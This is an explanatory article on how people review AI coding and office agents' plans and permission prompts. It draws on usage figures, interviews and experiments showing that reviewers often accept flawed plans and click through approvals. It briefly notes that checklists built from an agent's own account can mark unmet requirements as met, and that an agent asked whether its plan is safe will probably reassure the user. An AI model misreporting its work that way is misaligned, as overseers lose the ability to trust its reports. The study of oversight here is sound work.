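# Human review of AI agents' plans at work: when people check the steps and when they accept them

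## What happens when an AI agent proposes a plan and a person has to approve it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typed commands) or a database. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent takes an action, reads the result and uses it to choose the next one. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes an employee who gives an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the amount and vendor from each photograph, categorizes each expense and submits the claim through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

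AI agents can delete files, send messages and change records, so many can write out a plan of the steps they intend to take and wait for a person to review it. Plan approval is the person's decision to accept, change or reject the whole plan before the agent acts.

### From request to result

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the usual sequence. A programmer types a request and switches on "plan mode". The agent reads the project's files, runs commands to find out how the parts fit together, and writes a plan, all without changing the source code. It may also ask questions while planning. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, has a tool for asking questions. The agent can pause its research to offer the user a choice of designs, or to ask where a configuration file is instead of guessing (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, 2026).

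Tools differ in how they restrict the agent while it plans. Ronacher (2025), a software developer who looked inside Claude Code, found that a short predefined instruction put the agent into plan mode and that the file-editing tool remained available in that mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code blocks edits to the source code until the person approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has allowed the agent to bypass permissions. Gemini CLI limits the agent to a subset of its tools and lets it change only its own plan files.

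When the plan is ready, the agent stops. In Claude Code, the programmer can then accept the plan and let an automatic check vet the actions that follow, accept it but look at every edit, or send the agent back to planning with a note on what to change. With this choice, the programmer decides both whether the plan is good enough and how much of the later work to see. The programmer can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Once the plan is accepted, the agent edits files, runs commands, tests its work and reports what it did.

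In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) distinguish three texts in this process: the developer's request for a change, the agent's plan for making it, and the resulting code, which shows what the agent actually changed. They also point out that the person reads the plan to decide whether to approve it, while the agent follows it as detailed instructions, so a mistake in the plan tends to become a mistake in the work.

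Not every task gets a plan. Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for work in its code editor that touches many files or allows several designs, and going straight ahead with quick or familiar changes. OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent Codex similarly recommends planning first when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. Plan modes also exist outside ordinary programming. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, from the data company Snowflake, describes an agent that can run database commands in its normal mode but can only read in plan mode until a person approves its plan.

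Office agents may start work without a person approving the plan. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, the Cowork agent breaks a request into steps and starts on them at once. It typically pauses just before it sends an email, posts a message, schedules a meeting or shares a document.

### What a written plan contains

Most plans are never made public. Cursor, for instance, saves them in the user's home directory unless the user moves them into the project. But some developers store their plans with their code. For *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched the tools' plan folders in 36,710 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in May 2026 and found 85 plan files in ten projects. The practice was still new, since Cursor had introduced its plan mode only the previous October.

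The files ran from 14 to 901 lines, with an average of 178 lines or 876 words. Abubakar and colleagues sorted the sections of each file by content. Of the 85 files, 54 had a section on implementation steps, 46 on the files and locations to change, and 40 on testing. Fewer had sections on project background (29), architecture (26), and design constraints or decisions (21). One typical plan describes how to move a project's automated tests from one online service to another. It names the configuration files involved and requires proof that the new service works before anyone retires the old one. Such a requirement is a commitment that the person can check the finished work against after accepting the plan.

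None of the study's nine categories is for assumptions. An agent may well mention an assumption in a section on steps or findings, and the study did not count such mentions separately, but a reviewer who wants to know what the agent took for granted has no standard place to look. However, one project supplied 66 of the 85 files, and one developer contributed 64 of those, so the counts describe that developer's habits more than the profession's. The same broad categories appeared in the other nine projects, which had 19 files between them.

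### Six steps to merge customer records

An invented case shows why a missing assumption matters. An analyst at a mail-order firm asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent inspects the database and proposes this plan:

1. Read the customer table and count the records.
2. Treat records with the same email address as the same customer.
3. In each group, keep the record with the most recent update.
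4. Move the orders and invoices from the other records to the one kept.
5. Delete the other records.
6. Count the remaining records and report how many duplicates are gone.

The steps are in a sensible order, and the agent can carry out all of them. Step 2 will often be right, because people sometimes register twice with one address. But it is wrong for a married couple who share a mailbox, and for a small company whose five buyers order through the same office address. The merge would put one spouse's invoices in the other's account, and four of the five buyers would lose their customer records.

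### Four moments at which a person can step in

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company, about how they oversee their agents. The answers fell into four kinds of work: setting limits before the task, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The interviewers asked specifically about the time before, during and after the agent's work, so this division partly reflects their questions. It is still useful because the person has different information at each point.

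People can set limits on an agent before it proposes a plan. Codex, for example, has one setting for when the agent must ask permission to run a command and another for which files it can read or change. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed keeps a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete, while another had kept the default settings. A person who sets limits decides about whole classes of action without seeing individual steps. The analyst could give the agent a copy of the customer table and no access to the original. This would protect the original from step 2, but the merged copy would still be just as wrong.

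When the analyst is asked to approve the plan, she sees the whole method, including the rule in step 2, before any record changes. She can ask what happens to couples, or require a matching name as well as a matching address. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that approving a plan moves a person's oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy. It says users tend to want a say at that level, but gives no figures.

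The analyst's review depends on how much detail the agent wrote down. If step 2 had read "identify duplicate records", the plan would have been shorter and tidier, but it would not have helped her find the mistake. Some facts that would make a plan unworkable are not in the files the agent read. One of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed described a plan made impossible by a network restriction that another team had recorded deep in its own wiki. A second said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". If only the sales staff know the habits of the five buyers, the analyst will not think of asking them unless she recognises that step 2 is a guess.

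Once the agent is at work, the person may get permission prompts, each asking to allow a single action. How much a prompt reveals depends on the action. Cowork's prompt for an email shows the full text and the recipients, so the person can check nearly everything that matters about it. The analyst's prompt might ask only whether the agent may run merge.py, a script it has written. In that script, the email rule is a line of code that groups records by one column. She could open the file and find it, but nothing in the prompt suggests that she should. If she has already allowed thirty harmless commands that day, habituation (the fading of attention to repeated requests that are nearly always harmless) also makes her less likely to look.

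A user can also watch the agent work without being asked to approve anything. Most tools display the agent's trace, the step-by-step record of what it did, as it grows. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that a user can stop the agent at any moment with one key, or type a correction that the agent reads before its next step. Watching is voluntary, and the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely did it. The agent does not wait for the watcher, whereas plan approval and permission prompts are checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person decides.

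Permission prompts are becoming less common. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of them by default with an automatic check for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and it has since extended this change to its other plans. The check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It might stop the deletions in step 5, but it does not test whether two people who share a mailbox are one customer. Plan approval can remain without permission prompts for each action. In xAI's coding agent, automatic approval of single actions does not skip the review of the plan, according to the company's *Plan mode*. But a user who never asks for a plan may now have no checkpoint before the result.

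Review of the result comes last, when the person can examine the finished work. Developers talked about this kind of oversight most in the interviews. Programmers usually read a "diff", which shows every line added or removed. The analyst would get the count from step 6, which might be 48,000 records before and 41,300 after. The count would look like success whether or not the 6,700 missing records were true duplicates. To find the error, she would have to pull out some merged records and notice that the names differ.

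Once an agent has carried out a plan, it may be too late to undo a mistake. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can restore that copy, but Anthropic warns that this cannot reverse changes to databases or other remote systems. If an agent deletes customer records from a database, they are gone unless someone made a backup. For this kind of work, reviewing the plan is the last easy chance to catch the mistake.

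### Right and wrong acceptances

A plan is sound if carrying it out would give the person what they need, and flawed if not. The person can accept either kind of plan as proposed, or can reject or rewrite it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Flawed plan** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

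Over-reliance is accepting an AI's proposal when it is wrong, as the analyst does if she approves the six steps unchanged. Under-reliance is rejecting or rewriting a proposal when it is right, as she does if she throws out a plan that had matched names and postal addresses correctly and spends the afternoon merging records by hand. Real reviews often don't fit the table neatly, because a person can repair one step and overlook another. The revised plan is then a new proposal, which may also be flawed.

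Acceptance rates alone do not measure over-reliance (accepting flawed plans) or under-reliance (rejecting sound ones). Suppose five of 100 plans are flawed. A reviewer who accepts everything without reading is right 95 times but over-relies in all five flawed cases. A colleague who reads closely rejects three of the five flawed plans and ten of the 95 sound ones. He over-relies in two cases out of five, under-relies in ten out of 95 (about 11 percent), and is right only 88 times. Which of them is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each error does. If a needless rejection adds ten minutes of planning and accepting a flawed plan leads to lost customer records, the close reader is the better reviewer, even though he makes fewer correct decisions.

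Over-reliance is an outcome with several possible causes. The reviewer may be in a hurry, lack the knowledge to judge the plan, or show automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence.

Reliance also differs from trust, although everyday speech mixes the two. Trust is the expectation that the agent's proposals will be good, while reliance is the act of accepting a plan and letting the agent run. An analyst might accept a plan she distrusts because the deadline is in an hour, or send back one she trusts because company policy requires a colleague to look first. For oversight, as Felder and colleagues note, the important question is whether people's reliance matches how trustworthy the system is. A questionnaire about trust is not enough to establish this. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues, about agents using unfamiliar software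 libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." The developer is describing reliance on the model without any means of checking its work.

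## When do professionals read the steps, and when do they accept them unread?

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans and approve many prompts by reflex. That is probably right, but the two percentages aren't enough to show it. Anthropic does not say how many users it counted, over what period, or what it counted as a rejection, and it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

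### What a rejection rate can show

A rejection rate depends on how many bad proposals an agent makes as well as on how carefully people read them. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and 30 of the requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but lets through about 29 of the harmful ones on average.

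As a formula:

rejection rate = q × d + (1 − q) × f

Here q is the share of requests that are flawed, d is the share of flawed requests that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of sound requests that the reviewer rejects. Usage logs give only the total rejection rate on the left. If that rate is 3%, users caught at most three flawed requests per hundred requests of any kind, so if more than three were flawed, some went through. Finding d requires knowing which requests were flawed. The experimenters in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers knew this because they had planted the dangerous command themselves.

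The 39% rejection rate for plans may overstate how often users turn a plan down for good. A user who likes a plan except for one step can send Claude Code back to planning with a note, and Anthropic may count this as a rejection even if the user then accepts the revised plan. If every task ended with one accepted plan, the rate would still be 39% if users sent back about two plans for every three tasks (39 rejections to 61 acceptances). The figure still suggests that users read at least part of some plans, because it is hard to ask for a change otherwise, but it doesn't show how many of the accepted plans anyone read.

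Plans and prompts also reach people in different circumstances. Users tend to ask for a plan when a task is large or unclear, so a plan contains more to disagree with, while most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic notes. Many of the people with the least patience for prompts also no longer see them. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The 3% leaves out every action that ran without a prompt, so it would be lower as a share of everything the agent did.

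A simpler reason why people object to plans more often may be that plans and prompts cover different kinds of decisions. A plan contains many decisions about what to do, whereas a prompt usually concerns how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who has no opinion on which command should count the rows in a table has little reason to reject the one the agent proposes.

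*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity. Planning had the lowest share of developers granting high autonomy, at 34%, compared with 53% for testing.

Approval rates mean little when compared across products. HULA, an earlier coding agent from the software company Atlassian, required engineers to approve a file-by-file plan before it wrote any code. According to Felder and colleagues, engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. The lower figure for Claude Code, 61%, is not good evidence that reviewers have become stricter, because the tasks and plans were different and the two companies may not have counted requests for changes in the same way.

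### What changes with experience

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted users by how many sessions they had behind them. Those with fewer than 50 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

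Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company cautions that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some beginners may not have found the setting to change this. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of who supervises the agent.

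Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but only 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better work by the agent as well as less attention from users.

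The 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used agents heavily but rarely watched one at work, and when they did look, they skimmed. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users replace approval with watching. The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little because they split their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly enough that they could wait for the result.

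Those interviews took place in July and August 2025. A year later, 57% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed as agents took on longer tasks, but the survey question was also broad enough that a developer who looks up because the agent has been running for a suspiciously long time could truthfully answer yes. Several of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on cues like this.

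### Reading the plan or reading the result

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before designing Waypoint, their tool for reviewing plans. Six of them skimmed plans, set themselves a time limit or simply approved them. One would read a page at most, and another gave a plan "less than five minutes". The stored plan files that Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged 876 words, which most people can read in about four minutes. Five minutes is therefore enough to read such a plan once, but not to check its claims against the code.

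Five of the ten programmers Felder and colleagues interviewed had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. This can be a sensible way to save effort, and the interviewees described only minor problems as a result. One estimated that reading a section he had skipped would have saved him half an hour during deployment. Another said the agent's repeated requests for confirmation had created a habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan, which suggests that careless approval can spread from small requests to large ones. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks, so the counts show that some working programmers have these habits, but not how common the habits are.

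The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues sound more diligent. They often revised plans with the agent over several rounds, asking why it had proposed two classes (units of code) where one might do, or why it had arranged the folders in a certain way. If the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer would write the crucial lines of code himself and give them to it. Another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later. The developers worked on plans partly to save effort, since a design is easier to change than finished code.

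The two accounts are compatible. Someone who has disputed four drafts of a plan with an agent has less need to study the fifth, and many of the plans people skim are presumably for tasks they care less about. But both accounts rest on interviews, and people may best remember the times they were careful.

More worryingly, five of the 17 developers relied on the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done when they reviewed the finished work. "I just look at the plan," one said, and he did not care what the agent did in between. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this shortcut a heuristic. It replaces reading the code with the smaller job of checking a plan, and it works only if the plan was good and the agent followed it.

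In interviews by Felder and colleagues, the developer who spent less than five minutes on plans read the resulting code line by line, while another barely reviewed finished code because he had already seen it in the plan. Either approach can be reasonable, as long as one of the two reviews is thorough. The danger is that a person approves the plan with little review because she will check the result, then accepts the result because she approved the plan. Nobody in the interviews described doing both on the same task. But the analyst at the mail-order firm could easily skim the six steps, expecting to check the merged table, and then take the final count of records as proof that the plan had worked.

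Inspecting the code later also misses some actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any sign of it in the code it delivers. Wu and colleagues therefore asked separately about reviewing code and approving actions, and found little connection between the two. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs gave unexamined approval less often to four of the more dangerous kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

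### What makes people look more closely

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how people decide, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Some looked for particular details, with 32% checking which file the request named and 25% checking the command or title.

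People's caution depended heavily on what the agent asked to do. In the survey, 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% over requests they had not expected. Almost everyone was more willing to let the agent read something than change it. Recoverability also mattered, and 82% were more willing to grant a request in an isolated environment, where a mistake cannot spread. One interviewee who distrusted deletions kept backups so he could reverse them. Only 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

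Plan reviewers mention similar considerations. Some of the people Felder and colleagues interviewed sent small changes straight to the agent, and planned more carefully for large features, unfamiliar systems, sensitive components and work that depended on other teams. One remembered working without plans and getting "a huge changeset that I cannot review". A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, read every line because colleagues in meetings relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

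Large tasks get more planning but less human involvement in each step. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Part of Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving each step becomes unworkable as the number of steps grows. If so, oversight depends more on the plan in tasks where the plan is longest and hardest to check.

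Unfamiliar code also makes people want a plan while leaving them less able to judge one. The practitioners in the Waypoint interviews often checked whether the agent had understood their request without being able to tell whether its proposal would work. They found the proposal especially hard to judge in code they did not know. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", but by his own account he was not able to judge the code.

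People tend to check an agent less as they get used to it. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and about as many watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. Part of this is learning, since it makes sense to spend less time checking an agent that has handled a hundred similar jobs well. But interviewees also described clicking through prompts because there were too many to read. Anthropic's engineers call this approval fatigue, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes it to the product's own default prompts. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat a run of approvals as a lasting preference. A programmer who has allowed the same command 20 times may want it always allowed, or she may have stopped reading the requests.

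Deadlines can override all the other factors. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it. Another often approved requests without much thought because he was in a rush. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. None of these studies varied the deadline while keeping the task the same, so they cannot show how much less people read under a given amount of time pressure.

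The evidence is mixed on whether people take more care when more could go wrong, as they say they do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, respondents guarded sensitive files more closely than online access: 21% often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for going online or using connected services. But the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Respondents who were aware of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents also reported less checking: 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, against 43% of the rest. Their odds of doing so were still nearly three times as high after the researchers allowed for how long and how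 often people had used agents.

The findings may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Salerno and colleagues asked people to compare their own behaviour across requests, while Wu and colleagues compared different people. Someone can check a deletion more carefully than a file read and still approve far more of both than another person does. Developers of safety-critical systems may have other protections around their work, which would make each prompt matter less to them. The survey may also reflect how people answer questions, since respondents who tick many boxes and choose high ratings would produce the same pattern. This is a real possibility because the researchers had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had answered implausibly fast.

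Wu and colleagues found that consistent differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2%. The other 70% fitted neither pattern and includes measurement error. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions unexamined when the agent did ask. A team that requires plan approval can therefore expect very different reviews from two colleagues looking at the same plan.

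These are also self-reports, and they shift with the wording of the question. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The lower number is probably the better guide because it describes a behavior rather than a personal trait.

### Outside software

There is little evidence on how lawyers, accountants, doctors or office staff review an agent's plans. Programmers adopted agents first, and early in 2026 software engineering still accounted for nearly half of the actions that Anthropic saw from agents built on its models. No other field accounted for more than a few percent.

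People in other professions also use agents. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions for writing or data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic, which inferred people's occupations from the content of their sessions, found that management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing occupations outside software. The study measured who made the decisions and whether the work succeeded, so it doesn't show whether a lawyer who received a plan had read it.

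Programmers' reviewing habits will probably work less well in other professions. Programmers often skim a plan because they know they can test the result, compare it with the previous version and undo it. Anthropic points out that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that verifying an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Someone who accepts a half-read plan for reconciling a set of accounts may therefore be much less likely than a programmer to catch a mistake afterwards.

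A professional who doesn't code may be better able to judge the plan than any other part of the work. To explain what it means by expertise, Anthropic describes an accountant who has never used Python but tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles a special case at the end of the month. A diff would mean little to her, but if the plan states the rules in plain words, she can check each one.

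## When people do read a plan, do they find what is wrong with it?

Experiments that use plans with known flaws can measure how many flawed plans people catch, which usage logs cannot. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people whether they trusted an agent's plans for six everyday errands. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants who could not change the plans trusted, on average, 87% of the sound ones and 87% of the flawed ones.

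### Six errands and three flawed plans

The participants were paid volunteers from the online platform Prolific, and the errands were simulated. For each errand, the agent wrote a numbered plan of main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent began. Within each half, one group then approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while the other did not intervene. With this two-by-two design, He and colleagues could separate the effect of helping with the plan from that of supervising its execution.

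The plan for exchanging currency put both buying euros and selling dollars into one main step. Since the agent performed only one action per main step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. The plan for paying a credit card bill had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step to notify the customer, but the agent had no action for that, and in one run it sent the repair request twice instead.

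The ranges in this table cover the four groups of participants.

| Errand | Flaw in the agent's plan | Participants who judged the plan correctly | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 11–27% | 0–13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | No step to look up the card number | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Book a TV repair | Surplus final step | 3–10% | 36–52% |
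| Set alarms | None | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Book flights | None | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Participants judged the flawed plans correctly in only 3% to 27% of cases, compared with 75% to 97% for the sound plans. Across all six errands, they were right about half the time, about as often as if they had trusted every plan without reading it.

The scoring is somewhat harsh. He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan fell short of their top rating, but the credit card plan led to the right result about three times in four, so trusting it was not foolish. By the same rule, trust in the trip plan counted as correct, although the agent usually picked the wrong itinerary. Trust in the currency plan is the clearest failure of judgement. The plan never worked for the participants who could not edit it, yet 80% to 89% of them trusted it. To see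 the flaw, they had to know that each main step becomes one action, and the plan does not include this rule.

Letting people edit the plans helped very little, although 104 of the 121 participants who could do so changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the agent then completed both transactions in 10% to 13% of runs. That plan could be repaired with one click on a button that splits a step in two. The other two flawed plans got no better, and the three sound plans got worse, falling from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, the share of correct results dropped from around 92% to 78%.

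The same participants who let the flawed plans through also showed under-reliance. They deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some of the damage to the plans may have come from people trimming those that looked too long. Editing took more mental effort and left people less confident in the plans, but no better at judging them.

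### Newer models and more experienced reviewers

The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, and newer models write far fewer faulty plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) examined 200 plans from each of three models. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. A reviewer today will therefore see faulty plans less often, but this does not make her any better at recognising them. In most of the faulty plans, the overall logic was fine but the steps did not connect properly, for example because one step did not produce what the next one needed. Someone who only checks whether the steps come in a sensible order would miss these faults.

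The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. Nobody lost money if a simulated transfer failed, the bonus for a good plan or a correct result was five pence, and people recruited online had no reason to know how the agent's banking tools worked. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an accountant would do with a plan for her own ledgers, and she would probably catch more flaws. Still, a complete and orderly plan gave ordinary readers almost no sign that it was flawed.

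Experienced programmers also miss many errors in a closely related task, checking AI-written assertions about code. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a certain condition, so it serves much the same purpose as a commitment in a plan. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an AI-written assertion, and the programmers decided whether it described the function correctly. They recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence was roughly four out of five in both cases.

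*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which employees of a large technology company, twelve per study, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the last study, the agent ran on GPT-5, and the questions needed evidence from more than one screenshot. Half of its answers were wrong. Participants could consult the agent's trace and use the web freely, and had about five minutes per question. With the agent's usual display, they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong 73% of the time.

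The same people also judged answers with a new display, and the researchers varied which display came first. The new display added a list of the question's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant places in the trace. Accuracy was only slightly higher with it, at 77%. Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy differed only because they rejected two right answers with the usual display and none with the new one. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

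Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the usual display and 4.8 with the new one. Each average is based on 11 missed errors, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A plausible cause is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick beside it.

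### Checks that could not have exposed the fault

People can put a lot of effort into checking and still not find the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 programmers work through short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied automatic tests did not catch. The instructions included a warning that these tests covered only basic functionality. The programmers could run the finished code they were reviewing, so in that respect their job was easier than reviewing a plan.

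Participants checked more than the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, and they repaired the defect in 28. In 40 tasks they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, such as a wrong total on the screen, and in 30 they understood that evidence. They repaired 26 of those 30 defects, plus two others that they had found by different means.

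A check can easily miss a mistake. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero, but a programmer has to think of refunds before she can write that test.

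The programmers improved with practice, repairing 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had actually performed. They did extra checks about as often as before, in roughly 92% of tasks, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results more often. Repair rates also rose with experience, from 17% for self-described beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants repaired 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the errors in a task about overlapping gym classes.

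Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time was a better sign, as they spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although part of the difference must be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

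A reviewer cannot run a plan, so she needs other evidence. The analyst at the mail-order firm could ask the agent for twenty email addresses that appear on records with different first names. The list would show her within a minute what is wrong with step 2, but she will ask for it only if she already suspects that customers share mailboxes. Asking the agent whether the plan is safe is unlikely to reveal the error, because the agent will probably reassure her.

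People who notice a problem do not always act on it either. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant saw that the agent was taking its prices from a site other than the official one. He thought this defeated the purpose, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Why a plan is hard to check

A plan lists steps but usually leaves out the assumptions behind them. The analyst can read that the agent will treat records with the same email address as one customer, but the plan doesn't mention the assumption that no two customers share an email address. Besides reading the step, she has to work out what must be true for it to be right, and then ask whether it is true.

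People judge plans much better when they have all the information needed to check them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The rules, starting position and goal are fixed, so a patient reader can trace every move. Two plans came from a classical planner, a search program whose plans are always correct, and two came from GPT-4o, one of which was wrong. On average, participants judged 1.76 of the two classical plans correctly and 1.52 of the two GPT-4o plans, a difference that could be due to chance.

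The comparison is less informative than it looks, because a participant who accepted every plan would score two out of two on the classical planner and one out of two on GPT-4o. But the same figures allow a rough estimate of how often participants caught flawed plans. They rejected about 12% of the classical planner's sound plans. If they rejected GPT-4o's sound plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its flawed ones. That is several times the rate for flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues, although both groups were recruited through Prolific and neither had special training.

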